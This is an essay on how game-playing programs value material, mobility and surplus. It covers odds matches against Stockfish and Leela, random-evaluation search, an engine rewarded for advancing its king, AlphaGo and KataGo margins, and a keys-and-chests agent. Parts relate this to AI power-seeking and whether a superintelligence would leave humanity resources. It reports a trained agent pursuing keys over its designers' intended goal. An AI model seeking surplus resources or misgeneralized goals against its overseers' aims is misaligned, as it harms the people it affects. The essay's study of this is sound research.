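| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman puts the value of an extra piece at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. The figure for a player rated 2400 comes from many games against students, but the rest are rough impressions. Kaufman explains that weak players often blunder a piece or more, so starting with an extra one has little effect on the result.

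Suppose, as a simplified example, that a player starts three points ahead and both sides then lose material through mistakes that balance out on average. The final material balance follows a bell curve centered on the initial lead. If its standard deviation is 10 points, as it might be between beginners, the player finishes ahead 62% of the time. If it is 2 points, as it might be between masters, the player finishes ahead 93% of the time. The masters keep the lead more often because they make fewer mistakes that could reverse it.

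However, a piece can't become more valuable in every position as players get stronger. Between perfect players, an extra pawn is worth nothing if the position is still drawn, and an extra knight is worth half a point if it turns a draw into a win. So as players improve, small leads may stop mattering while larger ones become decisive.

### When the stronger player starts with less

Between unequal players, mistakes no longer balance out. Suppose the stronger player gains an average of 12 points over a game, with a standard deviation of 5. From an equal start, it finishes ahead 99.2% of the time, and an extra knight would raise this only to 99.9%. Between equal players with the same standard deviation, the knight would raise the chance of finishing ahead from 50% to 73%.

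The stronger player could start without its queen and still finish ahead 73% of the time, because the 12 points it gains exceed the 9 points the queen is worth. An extra piece therefore matters more as two equally strong players both improve, but less as the difference in strength between two players grows.

To test how much material a player's skill can replace, titotal played Stockfish 14 with pieces missing. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549, which would give titotal roughly a one-in-a-million chance in a normal game.

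| Stockfish starts without | Points missing | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| A rook | 5 | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 6 | About 50% |
| A queen | 9 | About 90% |

The samples are small, such as ten games at queen odds and about 50 at rook odds. The gap in results between the rook and the two bishops is still striking, since the handicaps differ by only one point. titotal attributes this to the rook usually staying in its corner until late in the game. Until then, Stockfish was in effect playing with equal material, and it often won back most of the deficit before the extra rook could take part.

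titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid big blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. At the start, titotal had 39 points to Stockfish's 30. If each side trades off its bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, so a 30% advantage becomes a 50% one. Trading also leaves the engine fewer pieces with which to set traps.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that planning the details is pointless because the amateur will lose anyway. titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, so a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh a large gap in intelligence. titotal added that the experiment provides very little evidence of how large that advantage would have to be outside chess.

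Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test, because it always prepares for the opponent's best replies. A grandmaster giving queen odds to an amateur would instead complicate the game and set traps, including some that a perfect opponent would see through. One commenter noticed the same weakness in endgames. When Stockfish is losing, its king often runs away to delay checkmate by a few moves, even though staying to defend would make the win harder for a human.

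### An engine built to expect mistakes

The objection turned out to be right. Several people working independently of the main project for Leela, a neural-network engine, have since built versions of it specifically for odds games, and these play such games far better than ordinary engines do.

They first had to solve an odd problem, which Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured by having Leela play a fixed opponent at queen odds. With Leela's usual search, looking at more positions helped only up to a point. Joshi's alternative, search-contempt, kept improving:

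| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela's usual search assumes that both sides play well. It examines a position many times and focuses increasingly on the opponent's best replies, so a longer search prepares for a stronger opponent. That is useful in a normal game, but when Leela plays without a queen, almost every line loses against good play. Once the search finds the flaw in a trap, it rejects the trap, even if the actual opponent would probably have fallen for it.

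Search-contempt stops the simulated opponent from improving during the search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it fixes the share of later visits that each reply receives. If that number is ten, and six visits went to a tempting capture and four to the correct defense, the search divides later visits in the same proportion, even if the capture turns out to lose. Leela still searches its own moves in the usual way, so it gets better at exploiting the mistake while the simulated opponent keeps making it at the same rate.

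This also affects how the engine treats its pieces. Joshi had Leela play itself from the normal starting position, searching 1,000 positions per move. With the usual search, both sides quickly exchanged pieces and reached drawn endgames. When each side fixed the other's replies after about five visits, the games were weaker but had many more unequal trades and long-term piece sacrifices. Joshi judged this from reading the games and didn't count the sacrifices. If that impression is right, an engine's willingness to give up material depends partly on the strength of the opponent it is preparing for, as well as on its own.

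The neural network needed different training too. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers used 100,000 to 500,000 games for each network. The developer Kolby Mcgowan explains in the same discussion that Leela plays one side of these games without a piece, while a network trained to imitate humans plays the other. The two never swap colors, so the new network learns from one color how to play with less material and from the other which mistakes humans make. Because the developers start from a strong existing network, they don't need the millions of games that training from scratch would take.

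KataGo, a Go program, learned something similar without human opponents. Its main developer explained in the LessWrong discussion that in some training games, one side can search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the other side learns to keep the position simple. Because the same network plays both sides, an overly effective trick soon stops working, which favors general strategies over specific traps.

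### How much skill can replace

In March 2025, shortly after search-contempt was added, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a human would need to break even with Leela. For games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move, his estimates, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, are 2550 when Leela starts without its queen, 3050 without a rook and 3200 without a knight. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was rated 3131, so Kaufman expected him to lose a match at knight odds.

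Several matches have since tested Leela against strong players:

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported May 5, 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Won 13, drew 2, lost 1 |
| Reported July 1, 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Won 7, drew 5, lost 2 |
| November 29, 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
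| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players at fast chess. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, points out that Nakamura's score of 12.5% at knight odds was good, because players in the world's top 50 had previously scored only 4%, with no wins, in 80 games against the same version of LeelaKnightOdds. Kaufman expected a balanced match if Nakamura had ten minutes per game plus five seconds per move.

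Nakamura did better in the rook match, but by less than the larger handicap might suggest. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Leela was running on faster hardware by then, though this probably helped only modestly. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the 14 games.

The Jerusalem event is a stricter test because the humans had plenty of time and could win prize money, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the average rating of the players at rook odds as 2166. Leela performed at a master-level rating of 2321, and did even better against the titled players. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

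Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on a 2026 challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight, a handicap of six points. The organizers offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 consecutive games. Leela at first scored over 86% against international masters and grandmasters, so the organizers added an extra second per move. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, then won the prize. The next best score at this speed was 25–32. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one made for rook odds. Its losses generally took more than 70 moves.

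These results overturn the figures in titotal's experiment. titotal had a Lichess blitz rating of 1200, while Kaufman estimates that a player needs a rating of 2550 to break even at queen odds. titotal's 90% score against Stockfish was therefore mainly due to how Stockfish plays. One LessWrong commenter suspected this and offered to bet that titotal couldn't come close to that score against Leela.

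titotal's more general claim, that a large enough handicap defeats any amount of skill, still fits the evidence. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a person who had played only about 15 normal games of chess describes beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights, a handicap of 12 points. It took about ten attempts.

The online data probably makes Leela look somewhat better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning move on to a harder setting, while those who keep losing stay interested. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. At rook odds, Leela's results against humans corresponded to a rating of 2909 in blitz but 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that strong humans play about 500 points better with that much more time in normal chess, so extra time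 seems to help them slightly more in odds games.

The matches also changed how Kaufman values the pieces at the start of a game. Kaufman now puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. This makes a rook worth a third more than a knight, the same ratio as in Pav's games between copies of Stockfish. It is also consistent with titotal's trouble at rook odds. The Leela Chess Zero project describes the usual values as endgame values.

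Leela's odds versions also avoid even trades, for the same reason that titotal sought them. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. An engine that starts with less may therefore have more pieces left at move 30 than a normal engine would in the same situation, although it is still behind. If a study counts only the engine's own pieces, this could look like a general tendency to accumulate, so the study should also count the opponent's pieces.

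## What engines with arbitrary goals seek as they search deeper

Researchers can give a chess program a goal other than winning, then increase its search depth to see what helps it achieve that goal.

*Random Evaluations in Chess* (Beal and Smith, 1994) describes a program that searches a fixed number of half-moves ahead, gives each position at the end of its search a random number instead of an evaluation, and chooses its move by minimax. At depth 1 it plays randomly, because each legal move gets one random number and is equally likely to get the highest. It plays much better as it searches deeper, even though the numbers are still random.

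### Random numbers against zeros

A program that looks ahead has an advantage over one that picks moves blindly, because it can detect upcoming checkmates. To remove this advantage, Beal and Smith gave the opponent the same search depth and ability to recognize checkmate, but had it score every unfinished position as zero. Its moves therefore usually had tied scores, and it picked among the tied moves at random.

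In two more matches, both programs counted material first and used the random numbers or zeros only to choose between lines with equal material. In one of these matches, the programs also played out any captures before counting. Smith's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (2000), reprints the paper with the scores of the programs that used random numbers, where a draw counts as half a win.

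| Depth in half-moves | No material count | Material first | Material first, captures played out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

The figures for depths 1 to 4 come from 1,000 games each. At depth 5, the program that used only random numbers won all 200 of its games.

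In each of Beal and Smith's matches, both programs searched to the same depth, so the table shows how much better random numbers are than zeros at that depth. Some later retellings say that deep random searches beat shallow ones, but Beal and Smith played no such matches.

The scores rise less steadily when the programs count material. Beal and Smith explain that a fixed-depth search often stops in the middle of an exchange, which distorts the count differently at odd and even depths. Random numbers still help a program that always puts material first, so they must be leading it to some advantage other than material.

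### Why random numbers favor mobility

Beal and Smith attribute this to mobility. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). A position with 2 available moves is therefore worth 0.67 on average, and one with 20 is worth 0.95. The same arithmetic favored the room with three exits over the room with one.

When the opponent is to move, the search assumes the opponent will pick the lowest number, which averages 1/(n + 1) for n possible replies. A position where the opponent has 2 replies is worth 0.33 on average, and one with 20 replies only 0.05.

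A search of two half-moves ends after the opponent's reply, so it responds only to the opponent's mobility. If one move allows 2 replies and another allows 20, the program rejects the move that could lead to the lowest of the 22 random scores. That score follows one of the 20 replies ten times out of eleven, so the program usually picks the move that restricts its opponent.

From depth 3 onward, the program's own mobility matters too. If a move allows m replies and the program then has k moves after each of them, the average value of the move is

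k/(k + 1) × 2k/(2k + 1) × … × mk/(mk + 1)

Suppose one move allows 2 replies with 4 moves after each, and another allows 4 replies with 2 moves after each. The first has an average value of 4/5 × 8/9, or 0.71, and the second has an average value of 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × 8/9, or 0.41. The program picks the first about 88% of the time. Both moves lead to eight final positions, so the preference depends on which player has more choices, not on how many positions the search reaches.

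Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. They say that one move dominates another if it never leaves the opponent with more choice later on and never leaves the player with less. They assume that all positions at the same level below a given move have the same number of legal moves. Under that assumption, if one move dominates another and the two differ at some level, the program is more likely to pick the dominant one.

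The theorem doesn't address winning, and a preference for mobility produces good play only in games where players with more choice tend to win. Chess seems to be such a game. Levene and Fenner cite Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between a player's number of legal moves and the share of games they won. Part of the correlation probably comes from material, since a player who is a rook ahead also has that rook's moves. Beal and Smith worked out the role of mobility from how the search operates and published no counts of legal moves from their games.

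Counting legal moves directly would have a slightly different effect, because a count at the end of the search ignores the choices along the way, while random numbers reward choice at every level. In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), a published exchange of letters, Beal suggests that random numbers might therefore work better than a count in very deep searches.

### Limits of the random experiment

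We can't always predict from mobility which of two moves the program will prefer. In an example from Levene and Fenner, one move leaves the opponent 2 replies and the player 3 moves after each, while another leaves the opponent 1 reply and the player 2 moves after it. As with Tarsney's two positions, neither is better in every respect, because the first gives the player more choice and the second restricts the opponent more. The program slightly favors the first move if it can assign only two different scores, but favors the second if it can assign three or more.

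Levene and Fenner also found that deeper search doesn't always help. Their proof that it can help applies only when good moves give the player much more choice, and the opponent much less, than bad moves do, and when the search deepens by at least two half-moves. If every position in a game had the same number of legal moves, random numbers would produce random play at any depth.

Beal expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but Go may be a partial exception. A Go player can place a stone on almost any empty point, so both players have about the same number of moves, and that number shrinks steadily as the board fills. Searching with random numbers therefore gives little benefit. Beal thought the benefit would return if the program also counted captured stones, but had not tested this.

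The experiment is also an unusual test of arbitrary goals because the program has no lasting goal. It gets new random numbers for each search, so a position it headed for on one move may score badly on the next. An agent that kept the same random ranking of positions throughout the game would be closer to the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem. It would have reason to favor mobility early, when it can still reach many positions, but might later give up mobility to reach the position it ranks highest.

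The program's goals were also not completely random, since it still recognized checkmate. In their theory, Levene and Fenner score finished games at random too, and the preference for mobility remains.

### What happens to material

Beal and Smith published no piece counts, so we don't know whether random numbers also led the program to gather material. They may have, because losing its queen would usually take away many of the program's moves, and capturing the opponent's queen would take away many of the opponent's. But a trapped queen adds few moves, and a pawn that is in the way of other pieces may block more moves than it adds. A program that uses only random numbers assigns no value to the pawn itself.

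There is evidence that deeper search makes material more valuable when the goal is to win. Smith had a chess program learn piece values by playing, with five runs at each search depth. The thesis reports the values before dividing them by the value of a pawn, so they can show whether material as a whole becomes more or less valuable as search deepens.

| Depth in half-moves | Pawn | Knight | Queen |
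|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.56 | 6.57 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 2.09 | 7.65 |

All three values rise at each step, and also from depth 1 to 3 to 5. As in Kaufman's estimates for knight odds, a likely reason is that stronger players make fewer of the blunders that cancel a material lead.

These results seem to conflict with ChessBase's summary of the AlphaZero study, in which material lost importance late in training. But Smith's runs adjusted only the piece values, so king safety and mobility had no weights that could grow at material's expense. Smith's programs were also much weaker than AlphaZero. His results show that a simple program can rely more on material as it searches deeper, even if a program with a richer evaluation comes to rely on it less.

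### An engine rewarded for advancing its king

The programmer Hastings Greer gave an engine an arbitrary goal that stayed the same throughout the game. Greer took a version of Stockfish that still had a handwritten evaluation and rewarded it for every step its king took up the board. As a joke, Greer wanted to create fake games that made the Bongcloud, an opening in which the king comes out on the second move, look like a good idea.

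At low search depths, the engine moved its king forward immediately. At high depths, it mostly attacked its opponent to make the king's advance safe, and advanced the king only late in the game. This ruined Greer's plan, because the games no longer showed a king marching out at the start. Greer found that the engine no longer seemed to value material, except for the queen. He guessed the exception was because the queen was powerful enough to help the king keep advancing.

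A simplified example shows how search depth could have this effect. Suppose the engine scores one point for each row its king advances. If the king sets out at once, it gains two rows in two moves, but checks then drive it back one row. If the engine first spends five moves exchanging the opponent's most dangerous pieces, the king can walk all seven rows to the far side. A search covering two of the engine's own moves compares 2 points with 0, so the engine sends the king out. A search covering twelve compares 1 point with 7, so the engine exchanges pieces first.

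About eight years later, Greer described the engine on LessWrong and won a $100 bounty offered for a surprising, natural and reproducible example of instrumental convergence. "Natural" meant that nobody had built the example to demonstrate the idea. Conquering the world in the strategy game Civilization IV would not count, because conquest is an intended way to win.

Greer's engine met these conditions well. Walking a king up the board doesn't obviously require an attack, and Greer had been trying to get the opposite behavior. Greer also shared the code and put the engine online for others to play. Some commenters objected to the demand for surprise, arguing that a theory should first pass ordinary tests, such as whether players gather gold in games where gold is useful.

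The person offering the bounty asked whether, at greater search depths, Stockfish's usual terms for bishops and lines of attack might outweigh the reward for advancing the king. Greer believed the modified evaluation contained only the king's advance, apart from checkmate, which Stockfish handles elsewhere in its code.

The engine still treated checkmate as the best or worst possible result. This is a serious complication because deeper search reveals more mates, so some of the attacks may have come from the ordinary goal of winning. A commenter suggested removing the checkmate score. They argued that an engine with the goal of advancing its king already has an incentive to avoid being mated, because the king can't advance after the game ends. Greer agreed that this was the right next step.

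Removing the score would also allow a sharper test. Giving checkmate ends the game too, so an engine whose only goal is to advance its king should avoid giving mate until the king reaches the far side. If such an engine attacked, took control of the board and then walked its king forward instead of giving mate, we could no longer explain the attack as an attempt to win.

The engine may also march its king late simply because an evaluation applied only at the end of the search gives no credit for advancing early. If the king needs seven moves and the search covers twelve, the engine can spend five moves on something else without lowering its score. On the next turn it can postpone the march again. This would explain the delay but not why the engine attacks in the meantime.

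Minimax also encourages fighting, because it assumes that the opponent will do everything possible to hold the king back, even if the actual opponent is just trying to play good chess. If the search assumed that the opponent would ignore the king, the engine would have less reason to attack. So Greer replaced the goal but kept the assumption, as in ordinary chess, that each player works against the other.

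Greer described the experiment from memory and gave one sample game, with no statistics on search depth, captures or piece counts. The game shows how a goal unrelated to winning can lead to an attack, but not how often it does or at what depth the change occurs.

### Games with the goal reversed

The goal can also be reversed, as in one form of suicide chess, where a player wins by forcing the opponent to checkmate them. By one account, the first half of such a game strongly resembles ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position before they can force the opponent's moves. The account includes no piece counts, but it is plausible given the rules.

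Suppose White wants to be checkmated and Black has 30 legal moves, one of which gives mate. Black will play one of the other 29. White has to take all of these away, which usually requires strong pieces that can attack the black king and restrict Black's other pieces. White therefore has a good reason to keep a queen and rooks, even while trying to be checkmated. However, White can't capture everything, because Black needs enough pieces to give mate.

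Players also use the name "suicide chess" for Antichess, which has very different rules. In Antichess, as Pav describes it, a player wins by having no legal move on their turn, either because they have lost all their pieces or because their remaining pawns are stuck. Players must capture when they can, but they can choose which capture to make. The king is an ordinary piece, so players can lose it without losing the game.

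Pav uses the same kind of model as for ordinary chess and finds that pieces in Antichess have negative values, meaning that an extra piece makes a player less likely to win. The values are smaller in absolute terms than in ordinary chess, and Pav believes position matters much more than material.

The first move shows how much position can matter even when both sides have the same pieces. Watkins used a large computer search to prove that White can always win by moving the pawn in front of the king one square. If White moves the pawn in front of the queen one square instead, Black wins easily.

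The losing move opens a diagonal for one of White's bishops. The added mobility would usually be useful in ordinary chess, but here it lets Black control where the bishop goes. Black can put a pawn on g5, where the bishop has to take it. From there the bishop attacks another pawn on e7, and if Black leaves that pawn in place, White must take it too.

Two rules therefore explain why pieces lose their value in Antichess but can still be useful when the aim is to be checkmated. The first is how a player wins. An Antichess player usually has to get rid of their pieces, so each extra piece is an obstacle, while a player who wants to be checkmated can keep every piece and still win.

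The second is compulsory capture. When captures are optional, a player can force the opponent's move only by leaving no good alternative, or no alternative at all. In Antichess, a single pawn can force a queen to move by standing where the queen must take it. A player can therefore control the opponent without strong pieces, while extra pieces can give the opponent more ways to force that player to capture.

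Instrumental convergence allows for exceptions like antichess, but antichess does show that material isn't useful for every goal within a game. Even mobility is useful only up to a point in antichess, because the winner finishes with no legal moves. Until then, having a choice of moves still helps, since a player with only one possible capture has to make it.

Control over what happens next is the most general means these agents pursue. An engine that scores positions with random numbers favors moves that give it more choice and its opponent less, and Greer's engine attacks to make its king's path safe. Material is worth gathering for these goals only when it provides mobility or safety, as a queen usually does.

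## Whether agents stop gathering once the win is secure

Worries about power-seeking are mostly about surplus, the resources an agent gathers beyond what it needs, like the investor's extra 100 coins in the invented coin game. Go is the best game for studying surplus because players win by a margin, but a bigger margin doesn't make the win count for more.

Two Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who plays second, also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws and makes the smallest possible winning margin half a point.

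### AlphaGo's small wins

AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how an early version learned from games against itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. The network that evaluates positions also learned to predict the winner, not the score.

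In AlphaGo's second game against Lee, commentators noticed that some of its moves seemed to give up points for no reason. Irpan (2016) explained that a game program maximizes its chance of winning. If one move gives a 90% chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives a 95% chance, usually by half a point, AlphaGo should choose the second. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move's average reward is 0.8 and the second's is 0.9.

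Fan's *Challenge Match*, a commentary for DeepMind, describes a more dramatic loss of points in the fifth game, where AlphaGo let a whole group of its stones die at move 58. Its estimated chance of winning barely changed. But the estimate had been only 56% at move 26 and the game was still open, so AlphaGo wasn't giving up points it could spare. The dead stones also made a strong move possible at the bottom of the board, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%.

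A later moment is more relevant. At move 91, Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory in the center. AlphaGo, which estimated its chance of winning at 84%, didn't defend it and soon chose a solid move elsewhere. Fan remarks that AlphaGo "never gets too attached to its own territory". Lee resigned at move 280, so the game has no final margin.

In May 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo aims only to win, whatever the margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*. New Atlas reports that its developers said it avoids risk and sometimes gives up points if that helps it later. Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close.

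A half-point win can also come from a close game, so this result alone doesn't show that AlphaGo gave points away. AlphaGo's games against itself are better evidence. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed many of them, often found that the winner was 1.5 or 2.5 points ahead with 20 moves to go and finished only half a point ahead. These careless moves never changed who won, but they also didn't seem to make the win any safer, so the developers' explanation that AlphaGo was avoiding risk doesn't explain them. A simpler explanation is that the win was already certain, so AlphaGo had no reason to prefer one winning move to another.

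### Why extra points stop mattering

A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, shows how the value of a point depends on the lead. They model a player's chance of winning as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead including komi, x is any extra bonus, and β measures how certain the lead is. If β is 1, a player who is 10 points ahead wins 99.995% of the time. Giving away three points lowers this to 99.91%, a difference that a program could easily miss. But if the player is only 1.5 points ahead, giving away three points lowers the chance of winning from 82% to 18%.

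AlphaGo can therefore waste points when it is far ahead and still fight for them in a close game. It can also stop wasting them when its lead is down to half a point, because losing one more point would lose the game.

A program that could calculate these chances exactly would still keep the three points in the first case, since 99.995% is better than 99.91%. Some of AlphaGo's apparent indifference may therefore come from imprecise estimates, and that part would shrink as the estimates improved. Late in a game, however, a player may be able to calculate every remaining line, and then, like a perfect chess player, it has no reason to prefer a bigger lead.

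The same indifference appears when a program is losing. If every move has almost no chance of winning, the program has little basis for choosing a narrow loss over a crushing one. It may try an absurd invasion because a failed one leaves it no worse off. This makes the program less useful in handicap games, where it needs to stay close until its opponent makes mistakes.

### KataGo's reward for points

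Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo has a goal that includes points as well as winning. Wu (2019) added points to the goal in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and playing with a handicap. A program that treats all winning moves alike is little help to a player who wants to learn good endgame technique.

KataGo's search maximizes the sum of two terms, which lightvector, in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum discussion, calls win/loss utility and score utility. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is

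u = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final lead, x₀ is KataGo's estimate of that lead at the start of its search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the 19-day training run and 0.4 after that.

On a full-size board with c at 0.4, finishing one point above the expected score adds about 0.013 to KataGo's utility. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02, because a win and a loss are 2 apart. One extra point is therefore worth about two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. KataGo would give up a point of score to raise that chance by one percentage point, but it would also accept a drop of half a percentage point to gain a point of score. AlphaGo had no reason to accept such a drop. In practice, KataGo averages over many possible scores, which makes a point worth somewhat less than this.

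The arctan function levels off, so very large gains count for little more than moderate ones. Ten extra points are worth about 6 percentage points of winning chance, but no number of extra points can be worth more than 20 percentage points. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would improve its score in simple and likely ways rather than try for large, unlikely gains.

But KataGo resets x₀ to the expected score before every search, so the next point is worth about the same however large the lead is. If x₀ stayed at zero, the next point would be worth only about a tenth as much to a program 60 points ahead as in an even game. The reward for extra points still levels off within each search, but KataGo has an incentive to gain them throughout the game.

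Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. Without these predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. They help because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. A program can benefit from learning to predict score and ownership even if it is rewarded only for winning.

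### The same network with and without an appetite for points

Wu doesn't report how much the score term changed KataGo's winning margins. Morandin and colleagues did measure this for SAI, their program for 9×9 Go. SAI can play normally or seek a higher score with the same neural network, so differences in the network can't explain a difference in margins between the two modes.

SAI seeks points by evaluating moves as if its lead were smaller than it is. If its chance of winning is 98%, for example, a medium setting can apply an imaginary points penalty that lowers its estimate to 74%, where each point makes a noticeable difference. At the most extreme setting, it always treats the position as even, so it tries to gain every point.

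When SAI sought points throughout a game against an equally strong opponent, it won by more but won much less often. It took more risks, and when it was behind, it overestimated its chances. Morandin and colleagues then had it seek points only when it was ahead. The table shows the largest average gains they report for one such setting. In games against itself, SAI switched to seeking points when its chance of winning passed 70%. Against the weakest opponent, it switched at 50%.

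| Opponent | SAI's color | Normal winning margin | Increase when seeking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Black | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| Itself | White | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Weakest opponent | Black | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| Weakest opponent | White | 7.5 | 28.7 |

These margins are estimates, because most games ended in resignation, but the differences are large for a board with only 81 points. As White, SAI normally beat the weakest opponent by 7.5 points, less than its margin against itself, although it could have won by far more. Waiting until it was ahead also prevented most of the loss of strength. As Black against itself, SAI normally won 30% of its games, and it won at least 26.8% at every setting tested.

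SAI could often win by far more points than it needed while giving up little, and whether it did depended on its goal. A researcher who used its normal margins to measure how many points it could win would therefore get too low a figure.

### Could Stockfish let someone have a pawn?

Chess has no margin of victory, so surplus means material that an engine keeps after its position is won. Stockfish will give up a rook in such a position to force checkmate, but it normally won't give one up for nothing, because its evaluation can keep rising long after the win is secure.

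This habit came up in a debate about whether a superintelligent AI would leave humanity a tiny share of the Sun's energy. One side argued that a version of Stockfish that let opponents have a pawn or two could not be both as simple and as strong as the original. Programmers could build one, but they would have to add something, because a general search for good chess moves already defends every pawn unless giving it up sets a trap. By the same argument, an AI that takes all useful resources would be simpler than one that makes an exception for humanity.

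A critic replied that anyone whose goal is to capture three pawns from Stockfish can easily do so by chasing pawns and ignoring everything else, and Stockfish will give them up while it wins the game. The other side answered that this is like selling dollar bills for 90 cents. Stockfish gives up the pawns because it gets something better, and its win then ends whatever the opponent was trying to do. The critic responded that losing does the player no harm and that they can start again, so Stockfish doesn't really oppose the player's separate goal.

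The two sides were partly discussing different things. The critic showed that an opponent can get pawns from Stockfish by accepting a worse position, while the original argument was about getting them without giving anything up in return.

Another participant described how to make Stockfish give pawns away. On each move, the program would give up a pawn for nothing if its evaluation was above +20 and would stay above +15 after the loss. The participant thought this would work and leave Stockfish unbeatable, but accepted that it would make the program more complicated. The programmer would also have to understand Stockfish's evaluations, and the change would last only because Stockfish can't rewrite itself.

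AlphaGo is evidence against the claim about simplicity, because it gives up points when it is winning without any added rule, while KataGo needs an extra term in its objective to keep collecting them. Stockfish may therefore avoid losing pawns more because of how it scores won positions than because of search in general. AlphaZero would be a better test of search because it learned only from game results.

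AlphaGo's carelessness is still weak evidence that an AI would leave resources for others. AlphaGo doesn't try to leave its opponent anything, and it defends every point that might decide the game. A game of Go also ends, so a win can become completely certain. An agent that can never be certain of keeping what it has achieved may always be slightly safer with more resources.

### An agent that collected too many keys

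AlphaGo's training included many games in which extra points made no difference. An agent that never has a surplus during training may not learn when to stop. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), also the source of the CoinRun experiment, describes such an agent, trained on a video game about keys and chests.

The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, all with twice as many chests as keys.

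Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays pictures of the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened.

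In a maze with 4 keys and 8 chests, every key opens another chest, so the rule "collect every key" works perfectly. The agent can't learn from that maze that the rule has a limit, and that with 8 keys and 4 chests, the last 4 keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues add that keys give more frequent feedback than chests, which may make the rule easier to learn than the real goal.

Collecting surplus keys also reduced the agent's reward. Its training discounted later rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 100-step detour for useless keys lowered the value of the next chest by about 10%. The agent thus lost reward by collecting keys that did not serve the goal its designers had set, whereas AlphaGo gave up points it did not need to win.

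The paper shows that reward was much lower in the new mazes, but doesn't report how many extra keys the agent collected on average. It also leaves open exactly what the agent learned. Collecting as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests, describes the agent's behavior well, but other rules might fit too. The agent may just have had a habit of heading for keys, without any plan that treated them as valuable.

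### How much surplus an agent needs to see

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to find out how often training must include surplus keys for agents to stop overvaluing them. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. They tested the agents only on the second kind. Agents given standard training put too much effort into keys unless about 10% or more of the training mazes had spare keys.

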